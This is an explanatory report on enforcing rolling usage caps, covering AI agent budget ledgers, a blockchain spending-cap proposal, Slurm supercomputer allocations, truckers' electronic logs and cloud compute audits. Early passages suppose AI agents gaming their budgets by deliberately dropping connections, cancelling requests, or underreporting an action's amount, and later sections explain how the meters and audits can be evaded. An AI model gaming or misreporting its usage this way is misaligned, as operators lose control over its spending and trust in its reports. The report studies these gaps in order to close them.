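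Sometimes a connection fails after an agent has sent a request, and nobody knows whether the provider carried it out. Recording no usage for that request may leave real usage out of the ledger, while retrying it may cause the provider to do the same work twice.

Before an agent starts an operation, Zhang's software records it and can reserve the maximum usage. If the operation definitely never started, the software releases the reservation. If it finished, the software charges the measured amount. If the outcome is unknown and there is no better measurement, the software charges the maximum and doesn't automatically repeat the operation after a restart. For some operations, it can later request a receipt from the provider that shows what happened.

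Charging the maximum for a lost operation overstates spending whenever the operation used less. If an agent reserves $0.50 for each of 100 operations and loses contact during five, the ledger charges $2.50 for those five even if none of them ran. But if the ledger charged nothing for lost operations, an agent could avoid its budget by breaking connections on purpose, just as it could cancel requests to avoid a gateway's cap. Charging the maximum is safer where an agent might do this, as long as the operation can't cost more than that.

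How long an overcharge lasts depends on the type of limit. The $2.50 counts toward a session total until the task ends, unless a receipt corrects it, but it stops counting toward a rolling 24-hour limit after a day.

### Caps on actions across several services

An agent can also do harm through actions that use few tokens, such as moving money. *ERC-8312*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, would cap the total an agent can draw through any number of services. Its developers are still discussing it on a public forum.

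One developer demonstrated that actions can cause the same race as model calls. An agent with a cap of 150 starts two actions of 100 each through different services. Both services check the recorded total before either action has settled, so both actions go through and the total reaches 200. Under the proposal, each action first reserves its amount in a single shared record on a blockchain. The first action reserves 100, and the blockchain rejects the second because only 50 remains. The developer ran this on a test network.

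The demonstration's developer also found ways to get around such a record. If anyone can cancel a reservation, an accomplice can cancel the first one while its action is still in progress, which frees room for the second. The proposal now allows only the party that made a reservation to confirm or cancel it. An agent could also report a small amount for a large action, so the developer recommends that the meter read the amount from the terms already agreed and stored.

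Another developer built an agent that moves investments between funds, with a cap on the total it can move. After the agent had moved 7,700 of the allowed 8,000, it tried to move another 500. The move satisfied every rule about the individual funds, but the program rejected it because only 300 was left.

The record supports continuous tracking, and because it is public, anyone can also use it later to recalculate the total and check whether it ever exceeded the cap. But it contains only the actions that go through it, so something else has to prevent the agent from moving money by another route. In the investment example, a program that controlled the funds did this.

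### Rolling limits and long-running agents

These tests mostly use totals that never fall. Ye and Tan state this for their contracts, and Khan assumes that no new allowance arrives when proving that spending stays within the budget. A rolling limit returns allowance as old usage expires, so the results don't show that the same programs would keep a rolling total correctly.

Expiry is complicated for long operations. Suppose a limit covers the last five hours, and an agent starts a six-hour task at 9:00 with a reservation for the whole task. If the ledger records the reservation as usage at 9:00, it expires at 14:00 while the agent is still working, and other agents can take the freed allowance. The reservation has to stay in the total until the task settles at 15:00, when the ledger has to assign the usage to the hours in which it happened. Usage from 9:00 to 10:00 has expired by then, but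 usage from 14:00 to 15:00 expires between 19:00 and 20:00.

The tests also provide little evidence about action-hours. Ye and Tan's contracts limit each agent's time separately, not the agents' combined time. Zhang's software comes closer because when an agent launches a program, the software counts the program's running time against that agent and every agent above it. That covers a six-hour computation, but the time a model spends generating text would need a separate timer.

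An operator could enforce an action-hour limit with short reservations that agents have to renew. Each agent might reserve five minutes at a time and stop if it couldn't reserve another five. With 24 agents, the outstanding reservations would never exceed two action-hours, however many days the agents worked. Each five-minute entry in the ledger would have its own timestamp, so usage would expire at most five minutes early or late. If the ledger failed, all the agents would stop within five minutes, as long as a program outside their control enforced the stop.

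Developers would have to test this design for longer than the limit's period, so that old usage expires while agents are still making reservations. With a simulated clock, they could cover several days in minutes. They should also interrupt some renewals, settle some tasks late and start new sub-agents just before the limit. They would need live runs to check whether agents stop on time, because an agent may have started programs that keep running after it stops.

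## Compute allocations on shared supercomputers

Research supercomputers also set aside capacity before a job starts, as Khan's program does before a model call, but a job may hold hundreds of chips for two days. A university or national laboratory gives each research project an allocation of computing time for a year or some other period. A program called a scheduler decides when jobs run and charges them to the projects. Many research and AI clusters use the Slurm scheduler.

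### One job from submission to completion

Suppose a researcher asks Slurm for 8 GPUs for 24 hours to train a model, so the job could use up to 192 GPU-hours. Slurm must first determine which account to charge. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, says the program keeps its records by cluster, account and user. If the researcher doesn't name an account, Slurm charges a default one. *QOSes and Charges*, by the US Department of Energy supercomputer centre NERSC, warns users about this because someone who works on two projects can easily charge the wrong one.

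Slurm then checks the account's limits. The limit most like a usage cap is GrpTRESMins. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines it as a cap on the resource-minutes of all past, present and future jobs in an account, where the resource can be GPUs, processors or memory. Suppose the account has a cap of 10,000 GPU-hours and has used 9,900. Under ordinary enforcement, Slurm starts the job because the total is still below the cap. After 12.5 hours, the job has used the last 100 GPU-hours, and Slurm kills every job in the account that uses GPUs, including those of the researcher's colleagues.

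Slurm updates the usage total while jobs are running. *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes an administrator who found in a test that the total changed about every five minutes and that Slurm cancelled jobs once the total crossed the limit. With a five-minute lag, a job on 8 GPUs can exceed the limit by 40 GPU-minutes, and a job on 1,200 GPUs by 100 GPU-hours.

### Starting only what the account can cover

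With a setting called "safe", Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough GPU-hours left for the full time requested. The researcher's job needs 192 GPU-hours and 100 remain, so it waits in the queue. If the researcher requested 12 hours instead, the job would need 96 GPU-hours and could start at once.

Under this setting, Slurm doesn't kill a running job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit after the job starts. This protects the researcher's work but delays the effect of a lower limit. If a job on 1,000 GPUs has 47 hours left when the administrator lowers the limit, it can use another 47,000 GPU-hours unless somebody cancels it.

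Slurm ends a job when its requested time runs out, so researchers have a reason to request more time than they expect to need. But longer requests reserve more of an account's allowance, which can limit how many jobs run at once. Suppose an account has 1,000 GPU-hours left and ten jobs to run, each of which will take 6 hours on 8 GPUs. The jobs will use 480 GPU-hours in total, so all ten could run at once. If each requests 48 hours, though, Slurm sets aside 384 GPU-hours per job and can start only two. It releases the unused time when they finish, but the balance eventually falls too low to run two at a time, so the ten jobs take 42 hours in total instead of 6.

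Another limit, GrpTRESRunMins, covers only the requested time that running jobs have left. A 24-hour job on 8 GPUs counts for 192 GPU-hours when it starts, 96 after half a day and nothing once it ends. This prevents one account from filling the machine with long jobs, but it doesn't limit total use over a month. Everyone in the account shares the limit. In an example from SchedMD's *Apply user resource throttling limits to all users*, the cap is 9,600 processor-minutes and two users' jobs take 4,800 each, so no one else in the account can start a job.

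### Gaps and errors in the ledger

Slurm doesn't apply these limits until the operator turns on enforcement. It also doesn't track GPUs by default, according to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, so the operator has to add them to the list of tracked resources.

Tracking each GPU model separately creates another gap. If a user is limited to one GPU of a certain model but requests two GPUs without naming a model, Slurm doesn't apply the limit and may assign two of that model. If the operator tracks only specific models, the same page says a request that names no model goes uncounted, while SchedMD's *slurm.conf* says it is recorded under a model that may be wrong. Also tracking GPUs of all models together ensures that they are at least counted.

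If the accounting database goes down, Slurm keeps using its last copy of the limits and queues new job records until the connection returns. During a long outage, the queue can fill up, and Slurm then starts dropping records. Slurm also loses track of an account's usage if the account is deleted.

An error can also make the total too high. *Impossibly high group max tres(cpu) minutes used preventing Jobs starting* (antony.cleave, 2017) describes an account with a cap of 4.5 million processor-minutes that couldn't run even a two-minute test. Its job records showed about 3.8 million minutes of use, but Slurm's check included another 43 billion, more than the whole cluster could have supplied since it was built. The site had to switch off the limits for the affected accounts.

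antony.cleave suspected an unfinished job in the database. The arithmetic fits this, because 42,949,671,750 is exactly what a ten-core job with no time limit would have left after two hours if Slurm stored "no limit" as the largest 32-bit number of minutes. The ticket contains no diagnosis, however.

The log in the same ticket also shows that 4.2 million minutes were still available, so the total that Slurm compared with the cap was about 285,000 minutes, far less than the 3.8 million in the job records. One likely reason is that Slurm can reduce the weight of old usage over time.

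### How a decaying total works

In a decaying total, usage that is *u* days old counts for 2^(−*u*/*H*) of its original amount, where *H* is the half-life. With a half-life of 14 days, 100 GPU-hours count as 50 after two weeks and 25 after four. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives a default half-life of seven days, and one of its sample configurations uses 14. By default, Slurm recalculates the decay every five minutes.

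The scheduler doesn't need to remember when each job ran. At every recalculation, it can multiply the old total by a factor *D* slightly below one and add the new usage. Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, quotes the formula from a Slurm presentation, which amounts to

total = *U*₀ + *D* *U*₁ + *D*² *U*₂ + …

where *U*₀ is usage in the current period, *U*₁ usage in the period before it, and so on. For five-minute periods and a 14-day half-life, *D* is about 0.99983.

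If an account uses 1,000 GPU-hours a day, the total rises until it loses as much each day through decay as it gains. The daily loss is the total multiplied by ln 2/*H*, so with a 14-day half-life the total settles at

1,000 × 14 / ln 2 ≈ 20,200 GPU-hours

A 14-day rolling total would be 14,000. The decaying total is higher because half of it comes from usage more than 14 days old, which the rolling total excludes.

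The two totals also respond differently to a burst. The table shows an account that uses 14,000 GPU-hours at once and then stops.

| Days after the burst | 14-day rolling total | Decaying total, 14-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 7 | 14,000 | 9,900 |
| 13 | 14,000 | 7,360 |
| 15 | 0 | 6,660 |
| 28 | 0 | 3,500 |
| 93 | 0 | 140 |

Old usage never disappears completely from a decaying total, but its weight falls to 1% after about 6.6 half-lives. That takes 93 days with a 14-day half-life, or 47 days with the default of seven.

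A rolling cap of 14,000 GPU-hours and a decaying cap of 20,200 both allow 1,000 GPU-hours a day indefinitely. But under the decaying cap, an idle account can use 20,200 at once and then continue at 1,000 a day, since that much decays every day. Its total over 14 days can reach 34,200, compared with 14,000 under the rolling cap. To guarantee at most 14,000 in any 14 days, the operator would have to lower the decaying cap to about 8,270, which allows only about 410 a day in steady use.

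SchedMD acknowledges that hard limits have less effect when usage decays. An operator can turn decay off and have Slurm reset the total every month or quarter, which creates a fixed window. SchedMD generally advises against this because the cluster could have no jobs to run if every account reached its limit. An operator who needs a true rolling total can calculate one from the start and end times in the job records.

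Many centres use the decaying total only to order the queue, a system called fair-share. Accounts that have used less than their share go first. An account that has used more waits longer, but Slurm never cuts it off.

### Charges and overruns at NERSC

NERSC's main machine, Perlmutter, consists of computers called nodes, and each GPU node has four GPUs. NERSC calculates a job's charge as

hours run × nodes × priority factor × machine factor

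The machine factor is currently one. The charge covers the capacity that a job made unavailable to others, whether or not the job used it. A job that reserves 100 nodes and runs on only one is charged for all 100. It is charged only for the time it actually ran, so requesting more time doesn't increase the charge.

Charging for allocated chips gives researchers a reason to release idle ones. Someone who leaves 8 GPUs idle for 12 hours overnight still uses 96 GPU-hours of their allocation. Allocated time is also easier to measure because the scheduler assigned the chips itself, whereas measuring how busy they were requires readings from every node. If two jobs share a node, Slurm's energy readings don't show how much energy each job used.

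The priority factor makes the charges a poor measure of total computing. High-priority jobs are charged twice the normal rate, or four times once a project has used 20% of its allocation on them, and jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes are charged half the normal rate. A ten-hour job is charged 1,270 node-hours on 127 nodes but only 640 on 128.

NERSC finalises the previous day's accounts early each morning and only then acts on negative balances. Without another check, a project that uses 100 nodes around the clock could exceed its allocation by up to 2,400 node-hours between updates. NLR, a US national laboratory, calculates the charge when each job ends, so a two-day job adds no charges until it finishes.

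Projects that use up their allocated time at NERSC can still run jobs in the "overrun" queue, which makes use of nodes that might otherwise be idle. These jobs are free and have the lowest priority, and other jobs can displace them after two hours. Because they are free, they don't add to the project's charged total, so a limit on total computing would have to count actual node-hours instead.

### Deadlines and refunds

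A yearly allocation encourages researchers to save time for the end of the year. For example, a project that had used only 40,000 of its 120,000 node-hours after 11 months would need about 111 nodes running continuously to use the rest in the last 30 days. If many projects did this, the machine wouldn't have enough nodes for them all. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, the centre can take time back from projects that fall behind a certain pace and give it to others. A rolling limit has no such deadline, because allowance becomes available continuously and can't be saved for a set date.

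Failed jobs also use up allocation. Michigan State University's computing centre, ICER, gives researchers who haven't bought hardware for its cluster 500,000 processor-hours and 10,000 GPU-hours a year. According to ICER's *CPU and GPU Hour Credits for Node Failures*, the scheduler counts usage continuously, whether or not a job succeeds. When failed nodes ended researchers' jobs, ICER compensated them by raising their annual limits, which leaves the record of how much computing took place intact.

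Other centres decide case by case. *Job Accounting*, from the NCSA supercomputer centre in Illinois, says that users can request refunds for failures beyond their control. Argonne National Laboratory's centre, ALCF, typically refunds at most four hours of a job's runtime because it expects programs to save their state regularly, according to its *Refund Policy*. A 100-node job that failed after 20 hours without saving would lose 2,000 node-hours and typically get back no more than 400. ALCF makes an exception if the fault prevented saving.

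### What a forced stop costs

The same saved states, called checkpoints, determine how much work a job loses when Slurm kills it at a limit. A job that saves every four hours and is stopped at a random moment loses two hours of work on average and four at most. On 512 GPUs, the average loss is 1,024 GPU-hours. The researcher then has to repeat the work, so the ledger counts those hours twice.

Saving more often reduces the loss but slows the job. If each save pauses the job for five minutes, saving hourly takes about 8% of its time and saving every four hours takes about 2%. A warning before the stop would avoid most of the loss, because the program could save at the last moment. SchedMD describes a grace period for jobs displaced by more urgent ones, but its default length is zero. The "safe" setting avoids stopping jobs at the account's cap, but leaves some allowance unused while they wait.

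### Why jobs are easier to count than AI requests

A job that runs on 1,000 GPUs for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours, which the scheduler can calculate from only the job's start time, end time and number of GPUs. If the same GPUs ran an AI service and each answered five requests a second, a ledger with an entry for each request would grow by 432 million entries a day.

Supercomputer jobs are also easier to attribute to an account than AI requests. A large job usually has its nodes to itself, so all of their time is charged to one account. An AI service often processes several customers' requests on the same chip at once, so the operator needs a rule for dividing the chip's time among them. Supercomputer users also declare a job's maximum size and duration before it starts, whereas the length of a model's answer is unknown until the model finishes.

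Slurm's ordinary job records don't show how many AI agents are working inside a job. If a company runs an AI model on 100 GPUs as a single 24-hour job, Slurm records 2,400 GPU-hours whether the model serves 10 agents or 1,000. Slurm can cap GPU-hours, but a limit on action-hours would need a second meter inside the job.

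## Truck drivers' hours before and after electronic logging

US trucking regulators long had to rely on drivers to write down their own hours, whereas a supercomputer centre assigns its own chips and so knows which account used them and for how long. In December 2017, the government began requiring electronic devices that record driving time automatically. The limits stayed the same, so the change gives some evidence of what happens when use under a rolling limit is measured better.

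### The weekly and daily limits

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), drivers may not drive after 60 hours on duty in any 7 consecutive days, or after 70 hours in any 8 if their trucking company runs trucks every day of the week. On-duty time includes other work, such as loading. A driver who reaches the weekly limit can keep working but can't drive.

The limit applies to a driver's total hours across all carriers. Washington State Patrol's *CFR 395 HOS Overview* (2021) adds that hours in any other job count too. Someone who works 40 hours a week for a carrier and 25 in a warehouse is over the 60-hour limit, although neither employer's records show it.

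A driver can also reset the weekly total to zero by taking at least 34 consecutive hours off duty. The 7-day or 8-day period may end when that break begins, according to FindLaw's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*.

Drivers also have daily limits. They need 10 consecutive hours off duty before a shift and can't drive once 14 hours have passed since it began, according to CustomsMobile's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles*. Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that they can drive for up to 11 of those 14 hours. The 14-hour period resembles a session window because it starts when the driver comes on duty. But a new period can't start without 10 hours of rest, so a driver can't use up one allowance just before the period ends and go straight on to the next.

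### How hours expire over a week

J. J. Keller, a company that helps carriers comply with regulations, says drivers can calculate the hours available tomorrow under the 70-hour limit by adding up their on-duty time for today and the previous six days, then subtracting the total from 70. The table applies this to a driver who starts with no hours on record.

| Day | Hours left at the start of the day | Hours on duty |
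|---|---|---|
| Monday | 70 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 60 | 11 |
| Wednesday | 49 | 10 |
| Thursday | 39 | 9 |
| Friday | 30 | 11 |
| Saturday | 19 | 8 |
| Sunday | 11 | 7 |
| Monday | 4 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 11 | |

The driver has no hours left at the end of the second Monday. At midnight, the 10 hours from the first Monday stop counting toward the limit, so the driver can work 10 hours on Tuesday. The 11 hours from the first Tuesday stop counting the following night.

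This is the bucket method with one bucket per day. It leaves out the oldest, partly expired day, so it can understate the exact total. If the driver worked from noon to 22:00 on the first Monday and from 6:00 to noon on the second Tuesday, then at noon on that Tuesday the last 192 hours, or eight full days, contain 76 hours of work. The driver has still complied, because the rule uses daily totals.

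The restart, which bus drivers don't have, allows a larger excess. If the driver stopped work at 18:00 on Sunday and stayed off duty until 4:00 on Tuesday, all 70 hours would be available again. The driver could then work 14 hours a day from Tuesday to Saturday, which would bring the total to 85 hours on duty in the eight days from one Saturday to the next, all within the rules.

### What the device records

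Drivers using paper logbooks marked on a 24-hour grid when they were driving, doing other work, resting in the truck's sleeping compartment or off duty. Many logbooks had a "recap" page for the running total. Inspectors read the log at the roadside and could compare it with dated papers, such as fuel receipts. If a driver drove for 13 hours and wrote down 11, an inspector without such papers was unlikely to notice.

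An electronic logging device connects to the truck's engine and records when the truck is moving, how far it travels and where it is. Drivers log in so the device can assign the driving time to them, but they still enter by hand whether the rest of their time was work or rest. The device therefore tracks the 11-hour limit on driving much more accurately than the 60- or 70-hour weekly limit on work. A driver who spends three hours loading and enters them as rest gains three hours under the weekly limit, even if the record of driving is perfect.

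An electronic logging device doesn't stop the truck when the driver runs out of hours, so enforcement still depends on inspections. Suppose a driver can earn an extra $100 by exceeding the limit and the penalty is $1,000. Breaking the rule is then profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is at least one in ten.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, required electronic logging devices (ELDs) in its 2015 rule *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017. Strict enforcement, with higher penalties for driving without a device, began on 1 April 2018, according to *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by three researchers who studied the results.

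### Fewer violations but no fewer crashes

In 2015, the government predicted that electronic logging devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, the main study of the mandate, using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

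Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logging devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. Scott and colleagues used eight of these carriers as a control group and compared the change at small carriers with the change at these eight. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as bad weather.

Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large ones, and may have risen.

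The MHL News article gives before-and-after figures by carrier size. These differ from the journal's estimates because they are not adjusted for other influences.

| Change after the mandate | Owner-operators | Carriers with 2 to 6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per week | +11.6% | roughly the same rise | slight fall, not statistically significant |
| Unsafe driving violations per week | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

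Before the mandate, inspectors found intentional hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators, who work independently with their own trucks. The share fell to 8.0% in the first months and 6.0% under strict enforcement, then levelled off. The researchers think some violations persisted because inspections are infrequent.

They also suggest that unsafe driving increased because most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, and accurate records reduced the hours they could drive. A driver who drove for 12 hours at 60 miles an hour but logged only 11 hours covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, they would have to average about 65 miles an hour. The device measures hours, so it gives drivers no reason to avoid speeding.

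A later University of Arkansas study, *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices*, supports the idea that the mandate limited how much truckers drove. According to the study, carriers used to drive more when freight prices were high, and electronic logging devices restricted their ability to do so.

The evidence that crashes increased is weaker than the evidence that violations fell. Small carriers might have grown in number or driven more miles in 2018, so the researchers adjusted for shipment volumes and new carrier registrations. They still found no improvement relative to large carriers. Their data end less than nine months after the mandate began, so they can't show whether drivers later adapted. The unsafe driving figures include only what officers noticed and recorded.

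Elking (2022), in *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring*, used a similar comparison to study deaths and found no reduction and a possible increase. The government's prediction that the mandate would prevent 26 deaths a year could still be right. Elking puts fatal crashes involving large trucks at over 4,000 a year, so 26 fewer deaths would change the total by less than 1%, which is hard to detect among ordinary yearly variation.

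Elking also cites earlier research that found fewer crashes among carriers with more of the devices. Those carriers had chosen to install them, so they may already have been safer. Five years after enforcement began, the government still couldn't confirm that the mandate had made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

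Limiting hours reduces crashes only to the extent that long hours cause them and drivers don't offset the gain by taking other risks. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link between unsafe driving and those crashes. A regulator who looked only at hours violations would have judged the mandate a success.

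The researchers proposed more flexible hours for small carriers, whose drivers often have to wait at warehouses while workers load the truck. Large carriers can leave spare trailers there instead. FMCSA is preparing two pilot programmes for 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). One would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock, so that a three-hour wait no longer used up three hours of the shift. The other would let them split their rest differently. With a pause, the regulator has to decide which waiting is really rest, and exempting waiting time from an action-hour limit raises the same question.

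### False drivers and false logs

In December 2022, a truck going 65 to 70 miles an hour hit the back of a slow-moving bus in Virginia, killing three people. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus*, the federal investigation report, attributes the crash to the truck driver's fatigue from too much driving and too little opportunity to sleep. The carrier had created fictitious driver accounts in its logging system, which let real drivers exceed the limits on their hours.

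If one person drives for 18 hours and switches accounts halfway, a logging device that measures driving time correctly will still falsely show two people driving for nine hours each, both within the 11-hour limit. Two real drivers sharing a truck would produce the same record. The investigators recommended that logging systems keep an audit log of driver logins, licence numbers and changes to the list of drivers, with the date, time and person responsible for each entry.

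Other carriers falsified the driving time itself. On 12 November 2026, FMCSA removed 121 devices from its approved list, and manufacturers withdrew another 12. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* lists the kinds of fraud officials found. Some carriers could phone a support line and have driving time erased and rest periods added while the truck was moving. Others uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because somebody had shortened the driving time but not the distance. For example, a 520-mile trip takes eight hours at 65 miles an hour, but if the log shows only four hours, the truck appears to have averaged 130.

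An inspector can detect a log that implies an implausible speed by dividing distance by time, but a log with a plausible speed and an invented rest period is harder to catch. Some of the fall in recorded violations after 2017 could therefore reflect more convincing false logs, although the studies don't show how common these were.

Manufacturers have been able to certify their own logging devices since the mandate began. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) says nobody has to test them independently and many brands share the same faulty software. Removing one brand from the list therefore leaves the same fault in others.

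### Changes to the device rules since 2025

FMCSA has revoked electronic logging devices much more often in the past two years. It revoked 38 in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown*. In 2026, it revoked 60, then another 121 in November. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that FMCSA reinstated one of the 121 within a week and that carriers have until 12 January 2027 to replace the others.

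During the replacement period, drivers have to stop using the revoked device and return to paper logs or logging software, as FMCSA instructed carriers in an earlier revocation notice. Revoking a device can so bring back self-written records for up to 60 days. After the deadline, inspectors treat a driver who still uses the device as having no record and order them to stop driving.

In December 2025, FMCSA announced stricter checks on new devices. CDLLife (2025) reports that the agency now reviews technical specifications and compares each application with its lists of active, inactive and revoked devices. This should make it harder to re-register a revoked device under a new name. FMCSA has not said whether it will end self-certification. Land Line expected a proposal in November 2026 for wider changes to the device rules.

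Other recent decisions relaxed the requirements or left gaps in place. In June 2026, FMCSA's *Rescinding the Requirement for Electronic Logging Device Operator's Manual* (2026) removed the duty to keep the device's manual in the truck, which doesn't affect how hours are recorded. FMCSA has also kept the exemption for trucks from model years before 2000, according to its *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026). A carrier could therefore avoid automatic recording by running old trucks, though they would use more fuel and break down more often.

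### Why agents are harder to identify than drivers

With truck drivers, the main difficulty was finding out when they were driving. A device on the engine largely solves this, provided nobody alters its records. Timing is usually easier with AI agents, because the servers that run them can record when every call starts and ends. It is harder to tell whose limit the time counts against.

A driver can be in only one truck at a time and can't work more than 24 hours a day. If the same licence number appears in two moving trucks at once, at least one record is wrong. This check doesn't work for agents, because one account may legitimately run 100 copies at the same time.

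The carrier in the Virginia crash had to create fictitious people to get around the limit. Someone who runs agents can just open more accounts, perhaps with several providers, and each provider's records may show usage well below the cap. An audit log like the one the crash investigators proposed could show who opened each account and who started each agent. But if the accounts are in different companies' names, the log alone wouldn't show that the companies have the same owner.

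## Audits of cloud customers' cumulative compute

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers, which record who used how many chips and when. A government that wanted to limit a customer's computing could therefore check the provider's records instead of relying on the customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such an audit could work.

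The proposal is for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls on advanced AI chips. As of July 2026, those controls did not directly cover cloud access, so a foreign company that couldn't buy the chips might still be able to rent them. BIS can already attach conditions when it allows a foreign cloud provider to buy US chips, such as a cap on the computing the provider may supply to non-US customers. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access to the chips directly.

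### The proposed audit

The provider collects its logs of which chips it assigned to each customer, its billing records and, where available, readings of how busy the chips were. It calculates the FLOP used by each customer's jobs, adds them up and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year, it sends the totals to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald consider the audit relatively invasive, so they suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk countries who use more than "Y GPU-hours" in a quarter. They do not give a value for Y.

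The two researchers classify the audit as novel because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls, but they think it could start within about a year. They rate its effectiveness as medium, i.e. it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated customer could evade it. These ratings are their own judgement, and the researchers assess the cost only qualitatively. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so providers and accredited auditors would do most of the work, but the accreditation system doesn't exist yet.

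The audit also depends on documents from the provider, which could falsify them. An auditor could detect some false reports by comparing all customers' combined usage with the provider's capacity. A provider with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its customer records account for only 12 million, it has to explain whether the remaining hours were idle, used by its own staff or missing from the records. This check requires a reliable count of the provider's chips, which can also be faked. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers put non-working replica servers in a building to deceive inspectors.

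### From chip-hours to FLOP

The audit uses this formula:

FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A chip's peak rate is the most arithmetic it can do in a second, and its utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, close to that of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. At 100% utilisation, the chips would perform 7.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

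Real workloads fall well short of this because chips have to wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. The table applies this range to a cap of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any 90 days.

| Utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with the cap |
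|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 49% below |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% below |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 3% above |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 28% above |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 54% above |

The customer breaks the cap if utilisation is above 39%, so an auditor who knows only that it was between 30% and 50% can't tell whether the customer complied. If utilisation could be anywhere in the full range of 20% to 60%, the auditor could be sure of compliance only if the customer ran at most 650 chips, and sure of a violation only if it ran more than 1,950.

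Utilisation is hard for a cloud provider to measure. Erben and colleagues define it as a model's actual speed divided by the highest speed possible for that model on that hardware, so the provider would need details of the customer's model. When two programs share a chip, their utilisation can't be measured separately.

If the provider has no measurement, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default utilisation or estimate the FLOP from power consumption. A default makes the result predictable but turns the FLOP cap into a cap on chip-hours. At a default of 40%, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP always equals about 2.1 million chip-hours on this type of chip. A customer who achieved 60% could do 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time without appearing to break the cap. A default of 60% would prevent this but overstate the usage of every less efficient customer.

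The peak rate is also uncertain because it depends on the precision of the numbers used. Chips can typically do twice as many operations a second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. If a customer trains at 8-bit and the provider assumes 16-bit, the formula gives half the true figure at the same utilisation. When jobs at different precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the lowest precision, which may overstate the total.

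A provider can also undercount usage by subtracting idle time twice. If chips run at 40% utilisation for 45 days and sit idle for the other 45, their average utilisation over the 90 days is 20%. Multiplying that average by only the 45 active days gives half the true usage.

### What half-yearly totals leave out

Even a perfect FLOP count may not show whether a customer kept to a rolling limit. Suppose a cap applies to every 90-day period, but the provider reports only a total *T* for 180 days. At least half of *T* must fall in either the first 90 days or the last 90, so the customer used at least *T*/2 in its busiest 90 days. That figure is exactly *T*/2 if usage was steady, but it could be as high as *T* if the customer did all the work within 90 days.

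If a customer's usage is capped at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in any 90 days, a half-yearly total above 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP proves a violation. A total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't show whether the customer exceeded the cap, because the busiest 90 days could have used anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A total below the cap isn't conclusive either, because a 90-day period can overlap two reports. If a customer uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the last 45 days of one report and the same amount in the first 45 days of the next, each report shows a total below the cap, even though the customer used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over those 90 days. Quarterly reports would have the same problem.

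Daily totals would almost eliminate this uncertainty. Under steady use at 40% utilisation, the 1,000 chips in the example perform about 3.4 × 10²² FLOP a day, or about 1% of the cap. Providers could produce daily totals from the allocation logs that the audit already requires. They could also report only the total for the busiest 90-day period, as long as they included usage from before the reporting period began when calculating it.

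Even detailed half-yearly reports would reveal a March violation in July at the earliest. The provider could act sooner by refusing to assign more chips when a customer nears the cap, much as a supercomputer's scheduler does, but it can only count the usage in its own records.

### What to include in the total

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing an AI model. Several of them apply to rolling limits, though they were not written for that purpose.

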